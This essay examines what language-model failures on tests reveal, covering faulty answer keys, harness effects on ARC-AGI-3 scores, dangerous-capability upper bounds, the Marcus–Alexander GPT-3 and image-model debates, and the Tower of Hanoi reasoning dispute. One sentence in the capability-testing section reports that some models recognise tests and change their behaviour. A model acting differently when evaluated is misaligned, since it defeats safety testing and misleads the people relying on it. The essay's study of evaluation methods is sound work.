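Bad questions account for a larger share of failures as models improve. If five questions on a 100-question test have wrong answer keys, they account for a tenth of the failures of a model that gets 50 wrong, and half the failures of a model that gets ten wrong. The failures that remain on an old test therefore need the most careful checking. Three experts had already reviewed every problem in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30 percent of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were also broken.

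Researchers can also make a test too hard without noticing. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* tested whether models could name unfamiliar functions in a program, some of which the researchers wrote themselves. The paper acknowledges that the researchers expected the models to fail and may therefore have written functions whose names were hard to guess from what the code did. It suggests checking how often human readers can guess the names, which the researchers hadn't done, or having someone who doesn't know the hypothesis write the functions.

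Grading a model's answers against a key can also miss an ability the model shows elsewhere. *RPCBench* (2026) tests whether models object to faulty premises in requests for recommendations. In 6,625 of 31,172 responses, the model identified the faulty premise in its written reasoning but not in its final answer.

### One model with two scores

A model that acts over many steps needs a harness, which is software that calls the model, supplies its input and carries out its actions. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) define an agentic model as a language model plus a harness. A test score for an agentic model therefore measures the language model and the harness together.

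In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why its model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3 despite having solved open problems in mathematics. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. When the record grew too long, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI reran the test with the reasoning kept and long histories summarised. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it wrote only about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI has an interest in its model scoring well, but ARC Prize later reported a similar effect.

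That report, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), describes tests of OpenAI's newest model on a set of unpublished games, using two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

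| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra's best score was 62.7 percent in the Standard harness and 99.9 percent in the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. Someone who had seen only the Standard results would have thought that Astra needed to reason more before each move. More reasoning did help there, but the loss of Astra's earlier reasoning seems to have been the bigger problem.

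ARC Prize doesn't regard the Standard score as a mistake. It believes that a future system with general intelligence should manage with the minimal interface, and the shared interface allows a fair comparison between companies. Deciding what to write down is a skill, and Astra may have lost points for doing it badly. The 37 percent it missed therefore reflects how Astra performs with that harness, but doesn't show that Astra couldn't work out the games, because it worked out nearly all of them with the other harness.

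Comparisons are misleading when they mix results from different harnesses. News reports, including TNW's, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 percent on that harness, which is still a large improvement over Sol but a much smaller one than the reports implied. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a setup where it could write and run its own programs, so those results reflect the model and its tools together. ARC Prize cautioned that the human testers had no such tools.

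### Ruling an ability out

Companies that test models for dangerous abilities need upper bounds on what the models can do, since wrongly concluding that a model lacks such an ability could be harmful. The International AI Safety Report, a yearly review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, covers such testing. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, several companies released models with stronger safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

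"Could not rule out" is weaker than "found". It means the tests didn't show that the ability was low enough to be reassuring, which could be true even of a model that gives novices no real help. The companies still acted as if the ability might be there. That makes sense when overlooking an ability would do far more harm than adding an unnecessary safeguard, but less sense when deciding whether GPT-3 could follow a plot. AAP reports that some models can tell a test from ordinary use and change their behaviour, so a low score may not reflect a model's full ability.

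Evaluators can't try every prompt, but if a model fails under conditions more favourable than any in the range they care about, they may be able to infer that it would fail throughout that range. A model that can't translate a sentence with a dictionary in its prompt presumably can't translate it without one. Likewise, if a model fails a task after fine-tuning on expert demonstrations, with good tools and many attempts, a novice using an ordinary chat window is unlikely to get it to succeed.

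This reasoning assumes that giving a model more help improves its performance, but sometimes it does the opposite. GPT-3 was worse at sorting when Janus gave it solved examples than when the prompt looked like code and had no examples. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, Astra scored 35.2 percent with no reasoning effort and 17.5 percent with a little, so evaluators who tested it only with a little reasoning effort would have put its limit at about half of what it could do with none.

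## How past inferences from failures turned out

We can now compare some of the limits people inferred from language models' failures with what later models did. This comparison tests only the broadest conclusion, that no model of a certain kind can have a given ability. If GPT-4 answers a question that GPT-3 got wrong, GPT-3 may still have lacked the ability, because GPT-4 is a different network with different training.

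### Grape juice and a table saw

In August 2020, Ernest Davis and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published six GPT-3 failures in MIT Technology Review. In one, someone with a bad cold absent-mindedly adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, can't smell anything and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a host's dining table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3 has the host cut the door in half with a table saw.

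In *GPT-3, Bloviator*, Marcus and Davis (2020) concluded from these failures that GPT-3 learns "correlations between words, and nothing more". GPT-2 had the same weaknesses, and they argued that more data makes this kind of model more fluent but does not produce trustworthy intelligence.

The grape juice story is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model is trained to predict how a story continues, whether or not grape juice is dangerous. A writer who mentions that the drinker can't smell anything is usually preparing the reader for poison. The table saw is harder to explain this way, since few writers would have a host use one.

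Marcus and Davis (2020) give the full record in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. OpenAI hadn't given them access to GPT-3, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran 157 tests for them. He ran most prompts twice, once with GPT-3 always choosing the most probable token and once with some randomness. GPT-3 succeeded in 71 tests, failed in 70 and gave flawed answers in 16. Marcus and Davis call these totals "essentially meaningless" because they had designed the prompts to be difficult and had discarded, without counting them, any that a game based on GPT-3 handled reasonably.

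GPT-3 succeeded on at least two of the six published failures under the other sampling setting. With some randomness, it had the host take the table apart instead of sawing the door. In a story about stirring lemonade with a cigarette, the testers accepted the most probable continuation, in which the butt got stuck in the glass. In the random continuation, the cigarette fell on the floor, and the text then switched to the founding of the Cremation Association of North America. The magazine article printed only the failures, though it linked to the complete list.

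Marcus and Davis also found a prompt that led GPT-3 to answer the grape juice question correctly. It explained that some mixtures are dangerous and others fine, and offered two answers, from which GPT-3 chose "safe". One correct choice between two options is weak evidence of knowledge. Marcus and Davis objected instead that nobody can know in advance which wording will work. That is a good reason not to rely on GPT-3 for advice about what is safe to drink, but it doesn't establish that GPT-3 had no relevant knowledge, as the prompts about nonsense questions also showed.

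### Running the prompts again

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander, in *My Bet*, gave the six prompts to a newer version of GPT-3, along with nine that GPT-2 had failed when Marcus tested it in January 2020. By his count, the newer model got four and a half of the six right, and between five and seven of the nine. He also tried similar questions in place of the nine, in case OpenAI had trained the model on the originals.

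One of the nine failures was a sensible prediction that Marcus had counted as an error. He had given GPT-2 the words "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent", and it had continued with "Spanish", as the newer model did too. Most people from Trenton speak English, but as Alexander points out, native English speakers in America don't tell each other, in English, that they are fluent in it, so someone who writes that sentence is probably about to name another language. When Alexander asked for the likely first language of a person who grew up in Trenton, the model answered English.

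In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, Davis and Marcus (2022) then reran the whole collection, now 80 prompts at a single setting. They counted 50 percent as successes, compared with 45 percent in 2020. The answers were less bizarre and kept to the subject better, but the newer model got some things wrong that the older one had got right. When asked how many frogs are on a log if there are six, two leave and three join, GPT-3 correctly answered seven in 2020 but answered five in 2022.

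They object that Alexander retested only failures, so he could detect improvement but not deterioration. If an unchanged model gets each of these prompts right half the time, at random, rerunning six failures will produce three successes on average, and four or more about a third of the time.

Their own rerun doesn't settle much either. With so few tests, chance could easily explain both the five-point rise and the lack of a larger one. The grading was also strict. One answer about a diner with soup and no spoon suggested asking the waiter for one, but it failed because it added that you could ask for a fork or a straw if there were no spoons.

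A year later, *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reported that GPT-4 correctly answered every question in Alexander's post when given a short instruction to complete the prompts concisely. Anyone who had inferred from the six failures that models trained this way could never handle such cases was wrong.

Marcus had already denied drawing this inference. *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022) argues that the real question is whether the same general kinds of failure recur, not whether a model still fails on the same strings of words. Marcus accepted that the chance of a correct answer had probably gone up. But he thought the models still had no model of the world, and he offered to bet that he and Davis would find plenty of failures within a day of getting unrestricted access to GPT-4.

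That is a reasonable way to defend a broad claim, but the bet he offered would have been a poor test of it. A model that answers 99 in 100 questions correctly has a 95 percent chance of failing at least once in 300 questions, which two determined people can get through in a day. To infer a limit from such failures, someone has to say how often the model should fail and on what range of questions.

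### "Little will come of it"

Nost's July 2021 forecast covered more than Dumbledore. He thought making models larger mostly removed noise from abilities that small ones already showed. He predicted that larger models would be "highly impactful, but banal". They would automate routine work with language, but they wouldn't be smart in any way that GPT-2 wasn't. Their text would sound more like abstract reasoning, but this would have little effect.

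Part of nost's evidence was a blog bot he had moved from a model with 774 million parameters to one with 6.1 billion. The bot felt a little smarter, but he couldn't name anything it had learned to do. He thought models improved gradually at everything and almost never acquired an ability suddenly. GPT-3's arithmetic was the one exception he knew. In his notes of November 2021, he added that he had written this without knowing about BIG-Bench. Its preliminary results included two tasks on which models improved smoothly with size and two on which they improved suddenly at around 100 billion parameters.

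nost's remark about abstract reasoning has held up worst. He expected little to come of it, but by July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had solved open problems in mathematics. However, his forecast was about the effect of increasing a model's size, and Sol isn't simply a larger GPT-3. Developers have since added reinforcement learning and long chains of thought. He also expected a language model to work better inside a larger system with a critic like his own, and a model that checks its reasoning before answering at least resembles such a system.

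The Dumbledore forecast is hard to score for a different reason. Nost predicted fewer resurrections, not none, so any rate above zero would support his prediction. In contrast, janus recalled that GPT-2's trouble keeping track of objects could have convinced someone that language models would always have this problem. GPT-3 had little trouble with it.

### Five pictures and a hundred dollars

Alexander reran the prompts as part of his case for a bet about image models. The bet shows how people reason from a machine's odd mistakes to what machines of that kind can't do. It isn't evidence about whether failed predictions of human text reveal limits, because image models don't continue text, and DALL-E 2, the one that started the argument, was trained on an objective quite unlike next-token prediction.

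DALL-E 2 could draw an astronaut, a fox and lipstick, but when prompted to put lipstick on the fox, it tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. This is a failure of compositionality, the ability to combine parts correctly. Alexander expected a slightly better language model to fix most of this. A commenter, Vitor, replied that the failure came from the lack of an internal model of the world, and that truly solving it seemed "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building a general intelligence.

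They agreed on five prompts, including a llama with a bell on its tail and a stained glass picture of a woman with a raven on her shoulder and a key in its mouth. A model would get ten attempts at each. Vitor would owe Alexander $100 if, by 1 June 2025, at least one picture was right in every detail for three of the five prompts. Gwern would judge any dispute.

Three months later, Alexander declared victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. By his count, Google's Imagen had got three prompts right, with robots in place of people because it wouldn't draw humans. Readers objected, so Edwin Chen, who runs the data-labelling company Surge AI, had his staff check the pictures. They accepted only one, a cat in a top hat. The llama's bell looked more like a globe, and the robot farmer didn't look much like a farmer.

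| Date | Model | Prompts right | Who scored it |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 of 5 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander |

The optimists also made mistakes. The community on the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance that a model would satisfy Chen during 2023 at 90 percent (*In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality*, 2022), but Chen ruled that none had (*DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, 2024). Alexander reports in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* that GPT-4o eventually got all five scenes right at the first try, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had won.

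GPT-4o's first-try success matters because a model could have won the bet while getting nine pictures in ten wrong. The bet allowed ten pictures for each of five prompts and required at least one correct picture for three of the prompts. A model that gets a scene right one time in ten has a 65 percent chance of succeeding on a given prompt, and about a 77 percent chance of succeeding on three or more.

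Vitor may have been partly right about DALL-E 2. A reader commenting on a post by Marcus (2022) explained that DALL-E 2 had been trained by matching captions with images, and that treating a caption as an unordered bag of words is usually enough for that. On this account, it would have been surprising if DALL-E 2 had understood who was wearing the lipstick. Imagen used a large language model trained on ordinary text to interpret the prompt. So the failure may have shown a limit of one design, and the mistake was to extend it to every program that draws.

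### Counting moves in the Tower of Hanoi

The best-known recent case concerns models that reason before they answer. In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise a step at a time, and used a simulator to check every move.

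In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With $n$ discs, the shortest solution takes $2^n-1$ moves. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat, and nobody may be with another person's partner unless their own partner is there. The other two puzzles involve swapping coloured checkers along a line and restacking blocks.

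Shojaee and colleagues found that ordinary models did as well as reasoning models, or better, on easy puzzles. The reasoning models did better on harder puzzles, but beyond a certain puzzle size the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. Close to that point, the reasoning models also started writing less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt barely helped. The researchers concluded that the models were poor at exact computation and that current approaches might be running into fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

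The most widely shared reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, came from Alex Lawsen, who listed Anthropic's Claude Opus as a co-author. He later explained that it had started as a joke and contained errors. Two of its objections still deserved an answer. It argued that models failed the larger Hanoi puzzles because the full list of moves exceeded the output limit. It also pointed out that the river crossing puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, so the Apple team had marked models wrong on puzzles that can't be solved.

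The second objection is correct. Whether the first holds depends on the number of discs. At roughly ten tokens per move, 15 discs need about 330,000 tokens, far beyond the models' limit of 64,000. But the models were already failing at eight discs, which take 255 moves or about 2,500 tokens, and at ten discs, which take about 10,000 tokens.

A model's success rate can collapse to zero without its reasoning breaking down at a particular puzzle size. A model that makes each move correctly 99 percent of the time, regardless of the puzzle's size, and can't correct mistakes would solve the Tower of Hanoi 73 percent of the time with five discs, 28 percent with seven, 8 percent with eight, and almost never with ten.

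In the reply, Lawsen also asked models for a short program that would print the moves for 15 discs, and several produced one that worked. This shows that they could state the method, but it is weaker evidence that they could carry it out. The program is also a standard textbook exercise that they had surely seen many times.

Later experiments showed that the reply was right about the river crossing but mostly wrong about the Tower of Hanoi. For *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had a model give its Hanoi solution a few moves at a time. This removed the problem of output length, but the model still had trouble at around eight discs. When they used only river crossing puzzles that have a solution, the model solved some with more than 100 pairs.

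Elliot Meyerson and colleagues then built a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, making over a million moves without a mistake, as they reported in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). The system prompted a language model for one move at a time, gave it the strategy and the current position, and took a vote among several answers. Because software organised the work, the result isn't evidence that the model could have solved the puzzle alone. It does suggest that the original failures came more from slips during a long procedure than from an inability to make the next move. "Fundamental barriers" was too strong a description of those failures, although anyone who needs a model to follow a long procedure unaided had good reason to take them seriously.

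### Repaired examples, remaining weaknesses

After winning his bet, Alexander gave GPT-4o a harder image prompt. He asked for a fox in lipstick reading a newspaper with a given headline, with a red basketball under his arm and a raven on his shoulder holding a key in its mouth. GPT-4o couldn't get it quite right. Alexander compares this to a person who hears a long instruction once and can't hold all of it in mind, though he admits he can't prove the two are alike.

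Marcus's *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* accepts that Alexander won his bet, but denies that success on five known prompts shows mastery of compositionality. Marcus asked GPT-4o for a picture of five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels, and it failed four times in a row. In the first picture, the man had both arms and the bicycle had a wheel. Marcus expects people will still easily find such failures at the end of 2027, and attributes them to limits built into language models.

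His examples do show that GPT-4o hadn't mastered the skill in general. It is less clear that they show the same weakness as DALL-E 2's, since they combine more parts, several of them unusual. A commenter on Alexander's post found that ChatGPT's image generator handled lightly altered versions of Marcus's 2022 prompts, such as a horse riding a cowboy, but had trouble drawing a watch that showed 3:20. Such models tend to set every watch to 10:10. When the commenter asked ChatGPT to write code for the same drawing, it didn't use 10:10 but still got the time wrong. The commenter took this as a sign that ChatGPT had understood the request and had trouble with the drawing.

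Adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt improved GPT-3's scores on reasoning tests, but it did not make the model reliable on questions about death. Davis later tried the phrase on a question about a cow that died yesterday, asking when it would be alive again. GPT-3's answer was nine months, on the grounds that burying the cow takes a few hours and a new cow takes nine months to be born.

Some weaknesses in this family have lasted into 2026. Marcus complained that GPT-2 couldn't follow who did what to whom in a developing story. Today's models do that far better, yet most of the 11 models in the 2026 role-playing test still had characters act on speech they couldn't have understood. Other failures are disappearing faster than before. The best scores on ARC-AGI-3, for example, rose steeply within months of its release, even with the harness unchanged.

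In the comments under Alexander's post, Marcus says his main claim in 2022 was that scaling up training data alone wouldn't fix false statements and bad reasoning, and that this still seems true. The claim is hard to refute from the record, because developers didn't rely on scaling alone. But it then covers only one way of improving language models, so it no longer establishes a limit on what they can do.

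### Who keeps the record

Publishing a failure can affect how later models are trained. Marcus argues that developers can generate training examples for any known problem, and that outsiders can't check whether they have because the training data is secret. If so, a later model may pass the published prompts but fail others that are just as easy.

Publishing a failure does not necessarily help later models avoid it, however. A commenter on *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* noted that the blog posts contain GPT-3's bad continuations and no better ones. A base model that trains on such a post gets a lower loss by predicting "You are now dead" after the grape juice, so the post could make the mistake more likely. Deliberate training on corrected answers is a more serious concern. Researchers can check for it by writing new prompts of equal difficulty and comparing the scores. Marcus's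 prompt about five characters on a stage is not quite such a test, because it is harder than anything in the bet. His prompt about a scientist in a nightclub with a blue frisbee and a red basketball is closer to one, and GPT-4o got it right.

The cases people remember are also a biased sample. Suppose critics infer 100 limits and later models overcome half of them. If someone writes a follow-up for 80 percent of the limits that were overcome and only 20 percent of the rest, readers will see 40 refutations and 10 confirmations, and conclude that such inferences fail four times in five. Critics who collect failures that persist in later models create the opposite impression. Nobody kept a complete list of the limits people inferred in 2020, so we can't use the cases described here to estimate how often such inferences fail.

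Later models are better evidence of how widely a conclusion applies than of what the original model could do. The conclusions that did worst extended a few failures to every future model of a kind. Those that held up best stayed close to what the tester had observed, such as GPT-3's sensitivity to wording. Even in those cases, testing later models can't establish what GPT-3 knew. That would require testing the original network with more prompts or training it further, and OpenAI withdrew the original GPT-3 models from public use in January 2024.
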